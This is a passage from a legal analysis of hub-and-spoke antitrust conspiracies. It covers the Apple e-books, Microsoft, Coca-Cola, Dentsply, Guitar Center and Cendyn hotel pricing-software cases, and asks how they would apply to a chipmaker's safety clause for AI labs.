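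Toys "R" Us had carried messages between competitors. Cue went further and got the competitors to talk to each other, although they needed little encouragement. The publishers' chief executives called one another more than 100 times between 8 December, when Apple first contacted them, and 26 January, including 34 times from 19 to 21 January. Many of these calls were only attempts to reach someone, but the executives had made just one call in the week before Apple's first approach. Several executives denied at trial that they had discussed Apple's offer in these calls. Cote did not believe them, and treated the denials as evidence that they knew they had done wrong.

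### Amazon gives way

Five publishers had signed by 26 January. Two days later Sargent flew to Seattle and told Amazon to accept the agency model or wait seven months for the e-book editions of Macmillan's new books. Amazon responded by removing the "buy" buttons from all of Macmillan's titles, including the printed ones. It gave in after three days, and by then it had heard the same demand from all five publishers. Russell Grandinetti, an Amazon executive, testified that Amazon would not have negotiated an agency contract if only Macmillan had asked for one.

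In the contracts that followed, Amazon insisted on a different end date for each publisher so that they could not bargain as a group again.

Within about two weeks of the change, the five publishers' bestsellers cost an average of 42.7 per cent more at Amazon, and their e-books as a whole cost 18.6 per cent more. Over the next five months, the publishers priced almost all their bestsellers within 1 per cent of Apple's caps. One study found that publishers that had switched in early April sold 12.9 per cent fewer copies in the two weeks after the change than in a two-week period before it.

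Random House provides the best comparison. It kept the wholesale model in 2010, and its average prices stayed at around $8. It switched to the agency model in early 2011, after Apple held up one of its apps. Its prices then rose by 18.3 per cent and its e-book sales fell by 16.7 per cent.

Apple's economists pointed out that the average price of an e-book fell in the two years after its store opened. Cote gave this little weight because the economists had not accounted for other changes in a young market, such as the arrival of self-published authors.

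### Lawful clauses as evidence

Apple argued that each term of its contracts was lawful and that it had good business reasons for all of them. It contended that its conduct was therefore as consistent with independent action as with conspiracy, and that the government should lose under *Monsanto*.

Cote agreed that agency contracts, price caps and most-favoured-nation clauses can all be lawful. A company can also lawfully offer everyone a standard contract, negotiate with all its suppliers at the same time or share certain information with them. Amazon and Google later signed agency contracts with nearly identical terms, and she did not criticise them because neither had wanted prices to rise. She found that Apple's contracts were evidence of a conspiracy when considered together with the weeks of talks that produced them.

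Apple's reading of *Monsanto* was also too generous to defendants. Livingston explained that a plaintiff need not disprove every innocent explanation, as long as a reasonable person could find conspiracy more likely. She also saw no contradiction between Apple pursuing its own interests and joining a conspiracy. Apple wanted a profitable store, the publishers wanted higher e-book prices, and each needed the other's help to get what it wanted.

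The agreement among the publishers (the rim) was unusually easy to prove, since they had been coordinating against Amazon for a year before Apple met them. The decision is less helpful for assessing a hub that deals with companies that have never communicated with each other.

### Whether the organiser faces the per se rule

The Second Circuit upheld the verdict 2–1. In Livingston's view, the per se rule depends on the kind of restraint, not on each participant's position. Apple had organised and joined the important agreement, the horizontal one to raise prices, so it was liable on the same basis as the publishers. Apple's separate contracts might well have come under the rule of reason if the government had challenged those instead.

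She relied on earlier Supreme Court boycott cases, including *General Motors* and *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959). In *Klor's*, the justices held that a retailer could be liable per se if it got appliance makers and distributors to stop supplying a competing shop.

Even competitors who agree on prices sometimes qualify for an exception. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to composers who sold blanket licences to their music for a single fee, because licensing each song separately would have cost far too much. Livingston thought this exception covered only restraints connected with a joint venture or a similarly productive arrangement. Apple and the publishers had no such arrangement, and e-books could be sold without publishers agreeing on prices.

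Judge Raymond Lohier joined Judge Livingston's opinion on the per se rule but not the part that also condemned Apple under the rule of reason, so only she endorsed that part. In a short concurrence, Lohier saw some surface appeal in the argument that the market needed more competition for Amazon, but he did not think Apple could lawfully supply it by helping publishers fix prices.

Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, accepted that the publishers had conspired and that Apple had encouraged them, but he would have judged Apple's part under the rule of reason. He relied on the Supreme Court's statement in *Leegin* that a vertical agreement made to help a cartel "would need to be held unlawful under the rule of reason." He also thought it mattered that Apple had not colluded with any of its own competitors. Its competitor was Amazon, and everything Apple did was meant to take business from it.

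Livingston read the sentence in *Leegin* more narrowly. If manufacturers in a cartel each required their dealers to charge set prices, and the dealers signed without knowing about the cartel, it would make sense to examine those contracts under the rule of reason. That reasoning would not extend to a hub that knowingly joins the cartel. Her reading is probably better, because it would be odd for the Supreme Court to discard *Klor's* and *General Motors* in a passing remark.

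Jacobs had support from the Third Circuit, which in *Toledo Mack* (2008) had applied the rule of reason to a truck maker accused of using its contracts to support a conspiracy among its dealers. Jacobs complained that his colleagues had created a circuit split and put their own court on the wrong side of it.

Two months later, in *In re Musical Instruments*, a case about guitar makers and a large retailer, the Ninth Circuit said it breaks a hub-and-spoke conspiracy into its parts. It judges the hub's contracts under the rule of reason, even if the agreement among the spokes is unlawful per se.

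The difference could matter a good deal to a chipmaker or an AI lab, because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A court there is more likely to consider the benefits of a hub's contracts. But a plaintiff could still argue that the hub had joined the agreement among the spokes, as Apple did, so the circuits may differ less in practice than their descriptions suggest.

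### Competing with a dominant rival

Jacobs would have easily cleared Apple under the rule of reason. He thought the trial court had looked at the wrong market level. Apple competed as a retailer, and Amazon had 90 per cent of retail sales and sold the most popular titles below cost. Apple would have lost money if it matched those prices, and would have had few customers and a damaged brand if it charged more. Complaining to the Justice Department would have been useless, since the department already knew about Amazon's pricing and thought it was good for consumers. Two years after the change to agency pricing, Amazon's share had fallen to 60 per cent. Jacobs considered higher prices the natural result of ending sales below cost.

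Livingston replied that Apple had no right to enter a market on its own terms. Barnes & Noble had started selling e-books on the wholesale model in November 2009, and Google was planning to do the same. New competitors normally help consumers by offering something better or cheaper, but Apple arrived with an agreement that made e-books more expensive. If Amazon's low prices were an unlawful attempt to drive out rivals and raise prices later, Apple and the publishers could have sued, and Livingston called agreeing to raise prices instead "marketplace vigilantism".

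The fall in Amazon's share is Jacobs's strongest fact, but it is hard to assess because Cote had made no findings about competition between e-book shops. Jacobs was less convincing about the losses Apple faced. With the matching clause, Apple would have earned a commission of about $3 a copy even at Amazon's price of $9.99. But publishers would not accept the remaining $7 unless they could also raise Amazon's price. Apple's preferred way into the market therefore depended on readers paying more everywhere, including at Amazon.

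### The injunction and the settlement

Cote's order of September 2013 barred Apple from enforcing most-favoured-nation clauses against e-book publishers and from retaliating against publishers that dealt with other shops. It also temporarily barred Apple from making any agreement with the five publishers that limited its freedom to set or discount prices. This ban ended on a different date for each publisher, after 24 to 48 months, so that Apple would never renegotiate with all of them at once. Amazon had used staggered dates for the same reason.

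Cote also appointed an outside monitor, who proposed to charge Apple $1,265 an hour. Jacobs objected that the order gave the Justice Department, Apple's opponent, too much influence over the monitor's selection and pay.

All five publishers had settled before trial. In 2014 Apple agreed to pay $450 million to settle the states' and consumers' claims if the finding against it survived appeal. Of that, $400 million was for people who had bought e-books. The payment became due in March 2016, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

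### Which parts of the reasoning depend on price

The courts' method of finding an agreement does not depend on price, so a court could apply it to a chipmaker's safety clause. If the clause required outside tests that delayed every new model by three months, a lab that signed alone would fall behind its rivals, but it would lose much less if they signed too. If the clause required only a little reporting, each lab might sign it whatever the others did.

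Random House refused Apple's terms and gained sales as a result, so the other publishers could realistically have refused too. A lab that cannot do without a chipmaker's products has reason to sign whatever its rivals do, so its signature is weaker evidence than a publisher's that it was relying on its rivals to sign.

A supplier could copy Apple's matching clause without mentioning price, by using a term that costs a lab money unless its other chip and cloud suppliers impose the same safety condition. The lab would then have a reason to press those suppliers for it, as the publishers pressed Amazon. Such a term would be closer to Apple's clause than a promise to give every lab the same safety terms. Apple also gave that kind of reassurance, and Cote did not consider it unlawful in itself.

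Good intentions would not disprove an agreement. Cote accepted that some of Apple's motives might be "entirely appropriate or even admirable" but still found that Apple had joined the conspiracy.

On Livingston's reasoning, the hub faces whichever rule applies to the agreement among the spokes. Apple faced the per se rule because the publishers had agreed to fix prices. If labs agreed only to test their models, a court might well apply the rule of reason to both them and the chipmaker. An agreement to train fewer or smaller models would be riskier, because it could restrict output much as a cartel does. Whether a safety purpose could justify it is a separate question.

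A plaintiff would also lack the kind of price evidence available in the Apple case. The publishers moved almost all their bestsellers to Apple's caps within weeks, while Random House's prices hardly changed. To show a similar effect from a testing clause, a plaintiff might have to compare release dates or the range of services offered, and labs change both for many other reasons.

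## Identical supplier terms that courts found lawful or unproven as conspiracy

Apple lost at a trial in which the judge had the publishers' emails and phone records, but plaintiffs in other cases have had much less evidence. Between 2002 and 2015, four federal appeals courts refused to find a conspiracy among competitors that had accepted similar terms from the same powerful supplier or customer. A chipmaker defending a common safety clause would cite all four decisions.

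### Microsoft's licences with computer makers

The supplier most like a chipmaker is Microsoft in *Dickson v. Microsoft Corp.*, which the Fourth Circuit decided two to one in 2002. Microsoft had more than 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. The computer makers competed fiercely with one another but depended on Windows, which Microsoft licensed to them on similar terms. A maker could not remove icons, folders or Start menu entries, or change the sequence in which Windows first started up. Microsoft also built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows. The plaintiffs alleged that it also demanded exclusive dealing and charged a fee for every computer with a particular type of processor, which could discourage a maker from offering a competing operating system.

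Mark Dickson and the bankruptcy trustee of a company called Gravity sued in 1999 on behalf of people who bought computers from Compaq, Dell or PB Electronics. They alleged that the three makers joined Microsoft in a single conspiracy to protect its monopolies in operating systems, word processors and spreadsheets. In return, the makers allegedly received discounts, closer cooperation from Microsoft and some protection from rivals that might have undercut them with similar machines and cheaper software.

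That protection could have helped show a rim, since a maker gets it only if its rivals have signed too. But the plaintiffs asked the court to treat a rimless wheel as a single conspiracy under the Sherman Act, rather than arguing that they could prove a rim. The Sixth Circuit had suggested in *Elder-Beerman* (1972) that this might be possible in civil cases, even though *Kotteakos* had ruled it out in a criminal one.

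Judge Karen Williams thought the Sixth Circuit had misread *Kotteakos*, because the Supreme Court had distinguished civil from criminal cases in that opinion only when discussing which trial errors are harmless. She found *Kotteakos* clear on the main point, that "a wheel without a rim is not a single conspiracy."

If the computer makers had all joined one conspiracy, the court could have considered the combined effect of their licences. Without a rim, it had to consider each licence separately. The plaintiffs had tried to adapt by alleging two smaller conspiracies, one between Microsoft and Compaq and the other between Microsoft and Dell. Williams accepted that each licence was an agreement under Section 1, even if the computer maker had signed it reluctantly. But under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs had to show that Compaq's licence or Dell's licence could by itself substantially harm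 competition.

They could not, because they had refused to say what share of the computer market Compaq or Dell had. Calling them the largest makers was not enough. Williams pointed out that each might have 5 per cent of the market while many competitors had 4 per cent, so a rival browser kept off Compaq's machines could still reach most buyers through other makers. By contrast, she said, a promise by Microsoft to sell its software only to Compaq and Dell could harm competition whatever their shares. A chipmaker's promise to its existing customers not to supply any other lab would be similar.

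The buyers could not have recovered damages anyway. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Illinois Brick*, generally only a direct purchaser can sue an antitrust violator for an overcharge, and these buyers got Windows from the computer makers. Several other appeals courts make an exception when the firms in between were part of the conspiracy, but Williams read their decisions as covering only price-fixing. An AI lab's customers could face the same obstacle if they sued a chipmaker.

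Judge Roger Gregory dissented. Microsoft's plan could work only if more than one computer maker took part, and he thought each maker could see that, whereas no borrower's loan in *Kotteakos* had depended on another's. He relied on the passage in *Interstate Circuit* about competitors who accept an invitation to join a common plan. He also accused the majority of demanding evidence before the plaintiffs had been able to gather any. Their complaint was 58 pages long and named three of Microsoft's largest distributors, and he considered that ample for the start of a lawsuit.

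Gregory was right that Microsoft's plan needed many computer makers, since restricting one small maker would hardly have hurt a rival browser. But that doesn't mean each maker needed the others to accept the same terms. A computer maker that accepted Microsoft's terms alone would still have had Windows at a discount, whereas a film distributor that accepted O'Donnell's terms alone would have lost business from independent cinemas. Gregory's best evidence that the makers cared what the others did is the alleged protection from cheaper rivals, but the plaintiffs had not used it to make a case that the makers agreed with one another.

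The case is weaker authority on rimless-wheel conspiracies than its reputation might suggest, because Williams added in a footnote that the claims would have failed even if the plaintiffs had alleged a single conspiracy, since the complaint lacked facts about harm to competition.

### Coca-Cola's assurances to its distributors

A customer that obeys a supplier's costly terms will want to know that the supplier also enforces them against its competitors. The Second Circuit's *PepsiCo, Inc. v. the Coca-Cola Company* (2002) is the most helpful ruling for a supplier that wants to give its customers that assurance.

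In the late 1990s PepsiCo decided to deliver more of its fountain syrup, the concentrate for drinks in restaurants and cinemas, through independent food distributors. These distributors could bring a restaurant all its supplies at once. Coca-Cola already used many of them, and its contracts barred them from handling Pepsi. When PepsiCo approached the distributors, Coca-Cola began to enforce this loyalty policy.

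PepsiCo sued in 1998 and later claimed that the distributors had agreed with each other, through Coca-Cola, to boycott it. After eighteen months of discovery, its main evidence was that Coca-Cola had assured the distributors it would enforce the policy uniformly and had encouraged them to report violations. PepsiCo had no evidence that the distributors had communicated directly with each other. The appeals court held that no reasonable jury could find a horizontal agreement on this evidence and upheld summary judgment for Coca-Cola.

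When Coca-Cola assured distributors that it would enforce the rule uniformly, it was describing its own future conduct. Distributors learned from this that Coca-Cola would hold their competitors to the same rule, but not that any competitor had made its promise conditional on the others' promises. Toys "R" Us had gone further by passing promises and complaints between rivals, whereas Coca-Cola had only asked distributors to complain to it.

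PepsiCo relied on the toy case. The Second Circuit replied that the toy makers had abruptly changed how they dealt with the warehouse clubs, had communicated with each other, and had agreed to the retailer's demand only on condition that their competitors did too. It also noted that the judges in that case had deferred to the FTC and admitted that the evidence could be read either way. It therefore treated the toy makers' conduct as roughly the minimum a plaintiff must show.

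The comparison is fair on conditional promises but overstated in two ways. Most of the toy makers' messages went through the retailer, and the FTC said little about direct contact between toy makers. Judge Wood also decided only that the evidence against Toys "R" Us was sufficient, not that weaker evidence would always fail, so the Second Circuit added the minimum itself.

PepsiCo also failed to show that the policy harmed competition. Coca-Cola had agreements with only 377 of more than 2,000 independent distributors, and these agreements were short and could be ended by either side at will. PepsiCo had sold one of the largest distributors in 1997, the year it decided to use distributors, and had not tried those without Coca-Cola agreements. No customer testified that the policy had prevented it from getting Pepsi. In several bidding contests PepsiCo won the account or forced Coca-Cola to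 cut its price sharply.

### What Dentsply's dealers knew

Coca-Cola at least told the distributors in *PepsiCo* that others were under the same policy. In the Third Circuit's *Howard Hess Dental Laboratories Inc. v. Dentsply International, Inc.* (2010), the plaintiffs claimed that every competitor also knew the others had agreed and that the plan would fail without them.

Dentsply made artificial teeth and sold them through dealers to the laboratories that make dentures. Its Dealer Criterion 6 policy prevented dealers from adding other manufacturers' teeth to their range. Two laboratories sued Dentsply and some twenty dealers. They alleged that Dentsply had made clear to each dealer that every other dealer had to accept, and had accepted, the same exclusive arrangement. They also alleged that the dealers would all profit by charging laboratories inflated prices.

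Judge Michael Fisher upheld the dismissal because the laboratories had not plausibly alleged a rim, meaning an agreement among the dealers. They had repeatedly said that the dealers knew of one another's involvement, but gave no facts to make this plausible. The only conduct they described was each dealer separately signing a contract with Dentsply. Fisher saw some logic in the argument that the dealers stood to gain together. But a dealer that wanted to keep Dentsply's business and charge its higher prices had enough reason to sign without any promise from the others.

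Fisher never accepted that the laboratories had properly alleged the dealers' knowledge, so the decision doesn't quite hold that this knowledge was harmless. A complaint that quoted Dentsply's letters to the dealers might have got further, but it would still have had to explain why a dealer's decision depended on the other dealers' decisions.

There is good reason to require more than a customer's knowledge that its competitors received the same terms. In any business with standard contracts, customers know or can guess this. A dealer may learn that its rivals have signed and still sign for its own reasons. If such knowledge were enough to prove a conspiracy, a supplier could make its customers conspirators just by announcing its terms in advance, as *Colgate* allows. Knowledge matters much more when a firm would lose by signing alone, as the film distributors would have.

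The laboratories also argued that they had at least alleged a separate unlawful agreement between Dentsply and each dealer. Fisher replied that their complaint described one conspiracy, in which each defendant had agreed "with all of the others", and that they could not rewrite it on appeal. He did not decide whether a rimless conspiracy could ever be a valid theory.

### Guitar Center and its suppliers

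In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), the alleged hub was Guitar Center, a customer of the manufacturers and the largest seller of musical instruments in the United States. The plaintiffs, who had bought instruments there, said it made nearly a third of all retail sales. Between 2004 and 2009, Fender, Gibson, Yamaha, Hoshino and Kaman adopted policies that set a minimum price at which any retailer could advertise their guitars and amplifiers. The plaintiffs claimed that Guitar Center had pressed the five manufacturers to adopt these policies, and that the manufacturers had also agreed among themselves to do so.

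An FTC investigation of the industry's trade association gave the plaintiffs an unusually promising lead. The FTC alleged that, between 2005 and 2007, the association had arranged meetings at which competitors discussed minimum-price policies and the need for higher retail prices. The association settled without admitting anything. The trial judge then let the plaintiffs ask who attended the meetings and what they said or agreed there. The plaintiffs questioned the association's head and seven current or former employees of Guitar Center and the manufacturers, but still could not say which companies had agreed with which, or on what terms.

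The plaintiffs listed six plus factors. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the majority, rejected all six, while Judge Harry Pregerson thought that together they were enough for the case to continue.

| Plus factor | Bea | Pregerson |
|---|---|---|
| Shared motive | Every company would like higher profits | Suggestive alongside the other facts |
| Acts against self-interest | Guitar Center offered large orders in return | Raising prices while demand fell went against each company's interest |
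| Similar policies at the same time | The companies adopted them over several years | Three years is fairly short |
| FTC investigation | The statute involved does not require an agreement | It made an agreement more plausible |
| Trade association meetings | Attending and hearing proposals does not show agreement | Competitors discussed specific pricing policies there |
| Rising prices | The figures included cheap imports and other makers' guitars | Prices rose although sales fell |

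Bea's reasoning about self-interest matters most for supply contracts. He accepted that some decisions are so risky for a company acting alone that they suggest an agreement. The policy would have suggested collusion if no reasonable guitar maker would have adopted it without assurances that all the others would too. But the plaintiffs themselves alleged that Guitar Center pressured each manufacturer and promised to buy large volumes from those that gave in. Each company therefore had a reason to comply whatever its rivals did.

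He also thought competitors could adopt the same policy by following one another. A company can risk going first if it can easily reverse the decision, and the others may then copy it without promising anything.

Pregerson objected that this rested on untested assumptions about the guitar business. He said nobody had shown that prices were easy to change, or that a company in a competitive market would confidently raise them and wait for rivals to follow. He also pointed out that in 2006 the number of guitars sold fell by 9.62 per cent while the average price rose by 6.13 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the average could have risen even if the five companies had cut their prices.

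His complaint about discovery is stronger. The trial judge had barred the plaintiffs from asking about the policies' specific terms, which were confidential, and the courts then faulted them for being vague about terms and timing. Three law professors urged the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that it had flouted the Supreme Court's own pleading standards (Gurrieri, 2015, *Law Profs Say 9th Circ. Wrongly Tossed Guitar Antitrust Row*).

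Winston & Strawn's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Alleged Hub-and-Spoke MAP Conspiracy* (2015) noted that some might see a conflict with the Apple decision, in which the judges had counted parallel contracts, a common motive and higher prices as evidence of a conspiracy. The facts explain most of the difference. Apple's publishers were calling each other while they negotiated, and a judge had heard the witnesses, whereas the guitar buyers were still seeking discovery to look for such evidence.

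### Why retailer pressure led to different results

Toys "R" Us and Guitar Center were both very important customers that pressured their suppliers, so size can't easily explain why the cases ended differently. The pressure was an innocent explanation for the guitar makers' conduct, but it did not protect Toys "R" Us from liability.

Timing doesn't explain much either. Bea stressed that the guitar makers had adopted their policies over about three years, but the toy makers made their promises over a similar period.

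The important difference is whether the retailer's pressure was enough by itself to make a manufacturer agree. The toy makers had held out for assurances about their rivals, but the guitar buyers' complaint described no such hesitation. It alleged that a manufacturer gave Guitar Center the policy it wanted and got large orders in exchange.

The stage each case had reached mattered nearly as much. The FTC had the toy companies' notes and their executives' testimony before it ruled, while the guitar buyers had only the discovery the trial judge allowed, which was limited to trade meetings. The opinion doesn't show whether Guitar Center carried assurances between the manufacturers, as Toys "R" Us did.

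### The working rule and its limits

The decisions support the rule that competitors do not conspire merely by accepting the same terms from a supplier, even if each knows that the others have accepted them, as long as each has sufficient reason of its own to accept. The supplier can promise to enforce the terms evenly and ask for reports of violations. To prove a conspiracy, a plaintiff needs some fact that ties one competitor's acceptance to another's, such as a promise, relayed by the supplier, to accept if the others do.

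This rule concerns only whether the competitors agreed. The terms themselves can still be unlawful, and two of the four suppliers and customers lost over the same terms in other cases. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Microsoft had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act by forbidding computer makers to remove icons or alter the start-up sequence. It found that these restrictions protected a monopoly and had no legitimate justification. That court could consider Microsoft's licences with all the makers together. Williams had refused to do so because the plaintiffs in her case had alleged separate conspiracies.

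Dentsply had also lost a case brought by the Justice Department. The Third Circuit held in 2005 that the company had monopoly power and had used it to shut out competitors, mainly through Dealer Criterion 6. The resulting injunction was to last seven and a half years. So a supplier can defeat a claim that its customers conspired and still have to drop the contract term.

Bea similarly wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Guitar Center's conduct might be anticompetitive and perhaps even unlawful, but the plaintiffs had chosen not to challenge its separate agreements with the manufacturers. *PepsiCo* is the only one of these cases in which the judges examined evidence about the terms' effects and found no violation. Coca-Cola had 64 per cent of syrup sales among the three largest suppliers, which the court considered too little to show a monopoly without further evidence, and PepsiCo had other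 ways to reach customers. A dominant chipmaker whose clause covered every leading lab would find it harder to make the same defence.

Defendants cannot count on early dismissal. The Third Circuit still cites *Howard Hess* for the requirement that plaintiffs show a rim, meaning an agreement that connects the spokes. But in July 2026 it revived the Atlantic City hotel guests' complaint, which a trial judge had dismissed for failing to show one.

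## Shared software as the hub: hotel pricing and the Eturas travel platform

The Atlantic City guests claim that six casino-hotels stopped competing on room rates because they all took their prices from the same software. They have no phone records like those in the Apple case, and rely mainly on how the software used the hotels' data and how closely the hotels followed its recommendations. The vendor, Cendyn Group, also supplied hotels in Las Vegas, where guests had brought a similar lawsuit and lost.

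A chipmaker or cloud provider could also collect data from competing customers, score their compliance or enforce a term by technical means. The two hotel cases and a European case about a travel booking system help show when a system that does this can connect the spokes.

### The claim the Las Vegas guests gave up

Cendyn's main product, GuestREV, recommends room prices at least once a day, using the hotel's own current prices and bookings. Another tool, REVCaster, collected competitors' public prices. Cendyn acquired both in 2019 when it bought their owner, Rainmaker. Five hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip, including Caesars and Wynn, adopted GuestREV between 2004 and about 2014.

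The guests made two claims. The first was that the hotels had formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy by agreeing with each other to use the software and follow its prices. The trial judge dismissed it because the guests had not given enough facts to suggest such an agreement, and they abandoned that part of their appeal. They kept their second claim, that Cendyn's separate licences with the hotels had together raised prices, whether or not the hotels had agreed with each other.

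That was the only claim Judge Carlos Bea (2025) decided for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. He upheld the dismissal because the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. Each licence required Cendyn to provide software and the hotel to pay for it. A hotel could reject the recommended prices and buy other software as well.

Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If such a firm told several hotels that their guests liked to sleep late, the hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but they would compete just as hard as before. Higher prices did not prove harm to competition, since a company may raise its prices in a competitive market. Bea also refused to add up the effects of the separate licences, much as Judge Williams had refused to do with Microsoft's.

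The part of the opinion on the rule of reason is more controversial. Bea held that the licences were not even vertical agreements in the market for hotel rooms, because pricing software is not an input like labour or raw materials. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who may affect a hotel's profits without being part of its supply chain. He therefore treated the licences as ordinary sales contracts and saw no need to weigh their harms and benefits.

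The American Antitrust Institute, which had filed a brief in the case, objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*. It argued that Bea had created a new category of agreements that escape the rule of reason, contrary to a 1918 Supreme Court decision, and had exempted shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. Bea had reasoned that otherwise a hotel might have to defend its room rates in court because it had hired a painter for the dining room. The comparison is poor because a painter does not recommend room rates. But the institute overstated the exemption, because Bea left several questions open.

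Bea wrote in a footnote that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others. In another, he warned that the hotels' freedom to reject the recommendations would not protect them if they had agreed with each other to follow the recommendations. In 1960, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a price list that no dealer had to follow, because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point. Bea also left open whether a company restrains trade by giving an outside firm binding control of its prices.

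The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

*Gibson* would give a chipmaker limited help. Chips are an input to AI models, so a chipmaker's contracts with labs are ordinary vertical agreements. A clause requiring outside testing before release also limits how a lab competes, whereas Cendyn's licences did not require hotels to charge particular prices. A court would probably have to examine the clause under the rule of reason even if the labs had no agreement with each other.

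### What the Atlantic City guests alleged

The Atlantic City guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal. Unlike the Las Vegas guests, they also alleged that Cendyn's software combined the hotels' confidential data. According to their complaint, each hotel continuously sent in its current prices and the share of its rooms that were full. The software allegedly processed this information along with the same data from competitors, recommended prices several times a day and loaded them into each hotel's booking system.

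The hotels could change a recommended price, but only selected staff had permission. The guests alleged that Cendyn told hotels to override its recommendations only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that it scored each hotel on how often the hotel overrode them. They also alleged that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90 per cent of the time.

All six hotels were using the software by 28 June 2018, when the alleged conspiracy was under way. Between 2017 and 2019 their combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them.

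The trial judge dismissed the complaint in September 2024 for three main reasons. The hotels had adopted the software over fourteen years, from 2004 to 2018, so their conduct was not parallel. The guests had not shown that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, and the hotels still had the final say over their prices. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit rejected all three reasons in an opinion by Judge Theodore McKee.

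### How the court inferred a rim

On timing, McKee answered that the parallel conduct was the hotels' continued use of the software after mid-2018, together with the movement of prices and occupancy, and that the guests had not claimed the conspiracy began when the hotels bought the software. He added that software of this kind changes as it receives new data, so an opportunity to collude could arise years after a hotel signed up. At the hearing, the guests' lawyer said the pricing program at issue had not been available until 2009 or 2010. The court ignored this because it was not in the complaint.

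The pooled data mattered most. Competitors may lawfully exchange some information, but McKee saw little legitimate reason for a hotel to let its rivals benefit from its current prices and bookings. The guests also alleged that each hotel knew its recommended prices came from everyone's data and that the others knew this too. If so, each could be confident that its competitors would not undercut it. In the toy and e-book cases, Goddu and Cue had provided that confidence by telling companies what their rivals had promised.

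A hotel that knew its rivals' prices came from the same pooled data would still worry about being undercut if those rivals often ignored the recommendations. The 90 per cent figure and the restrictions on overrides made it more plausible that rivals would usually follow them. The hotels argued that they had kept control of their prices, but McKee replied that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they do not always stick to the agreement. He accepted that the claim might have failed if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations.

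The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Las Vegas guests had found the same number in Cendyn's marketing, so it may describe Cendyn's customers in general rather than these six hotels. Bea had also pointed out that a hotel may follow recommendations simply because it trusts them or finds it convenient. Discovery should at least establish how often each Atlantic City hotel followed the recommendations.

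The main evidence that the hotels had acted against their own interests was that they raised rates while rooms stood empty. Under Third Circuit precedent, courts treat such evidence with caution in markets with few sellers, where each may keep prices high because it expects the others to match any cut. McKee thought casino-hotels were different, because a guest who takes a cheap room may spend far more on gambling. According to state reports he cited, casinos brought in about 72 per cent of the industry's revenue in one year and 55 per cent in a later one, while rooms brought in 11 and 19 per cent. A hotel with falling occupancy would normally cut its rates to bring in gamblers. That these hotels did not do so supported an inference of collusion, and the court could "think of no other explanation."

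That goes too far, because a hotel can sometimes make more money by renting fewer rooms at a higher price, and Bea had seen nothing anticompetitive in software that helped hotels do this. Whether it made sense in Atlantic City depends on how much gambling revenue the hotels lost, which the complaint could hardly show in detail. Inflation may also explain part of the increase between 2019 and 2022. Hard Rock, one of the six, did not fit the pattern. It opened in 2018, its room rates showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

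McKee also relied on what Cendyn had said about competition. In May 2020 a hospitality publication quoted a former Cendyn vice president encouraging casino-hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. Cendyn had also allegedly led discussions on how to avoid price wars, which staff of the Atlantic City hotels attended. McKee took this to mean that the software could save the hotels from competing on price. These statements are good evidence of what Cendyn was selling but weaker evidence of what the hotels had agreed to, especially as the article appeared almost two years after the alleged conspiracy began.

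The guests also alleged that Cendyn told the hotels that if they all adopted the platform, its prices would draw on everyone's confidential data, and each hotel would earn more than it could by setting prices independently. This allegation would be more damaging if the guests can prove it. Such a pitch would resemble O'Donnell's letter, because every hotel would know that the plan depended on its competitors.

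The result is hard to reconcile entirely with the same court's decision in *Howard Hess*, where Judge Fisher gave no weight to bare assertions that the dental dealers knew of one another's involvement. The hotel guests' statements about what each hotel "understood" were not much more specific. But the guests also described a system through which the hotels could have learned this and explained why a hotel would be reluctant to keep its rates high alone, neither of which the dental laboratories had done.

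### The spreadsheet objection

The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, warned the court against making it unlawful for a whole industry to use the same software. It asked whether petrol stations broke the law if they used Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, and whether shops that bought the same market survey had joined a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

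McKee agreed that courts should be careful, but thought these examples left out the most important facts. A petrol station's spreadsheet contains only what the owner puts into it. The guests alleged that Cendyn collected confidential data from most of the market and used it to send the hotels prices that took effect automatically unless somebody intervened. By their account, the software set prices that the hotels should have set separately.

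He borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC. Under her test, if a man named Bob could not lawfully collect confidential pricing plans from every company in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably could not either. The comparison works well for software that uses current prices and bookings, but is less helpful for software that uses old or anonymised data, which the court did not have to consider.

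### A ruling on the complaint only

The court assumed that the guests' allegations were true and made no finding about how Cendyn's software works. It said the guests could not be expected to explain secret software in detail before they had any right to examine it. They will need evidence later in the case, and they may be wrong about the pooling.

Santoni (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, that the Third Circuit had refused the hotels' request to reconsider.

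Lawyers disagree about whether the two hotel decisions conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, saw a potential conflict that could bring the question to the Supreme Court. The law firm Arnold & Porter argued in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), republished by Mondaq, that the courts had applied the same legal standards to different facts. The law firm Paul, Weiss stressed that only the Third Circuit had ruled on a hub-and-spoke claim.

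| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed with each other through the software |
| Hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, according to the complaint |
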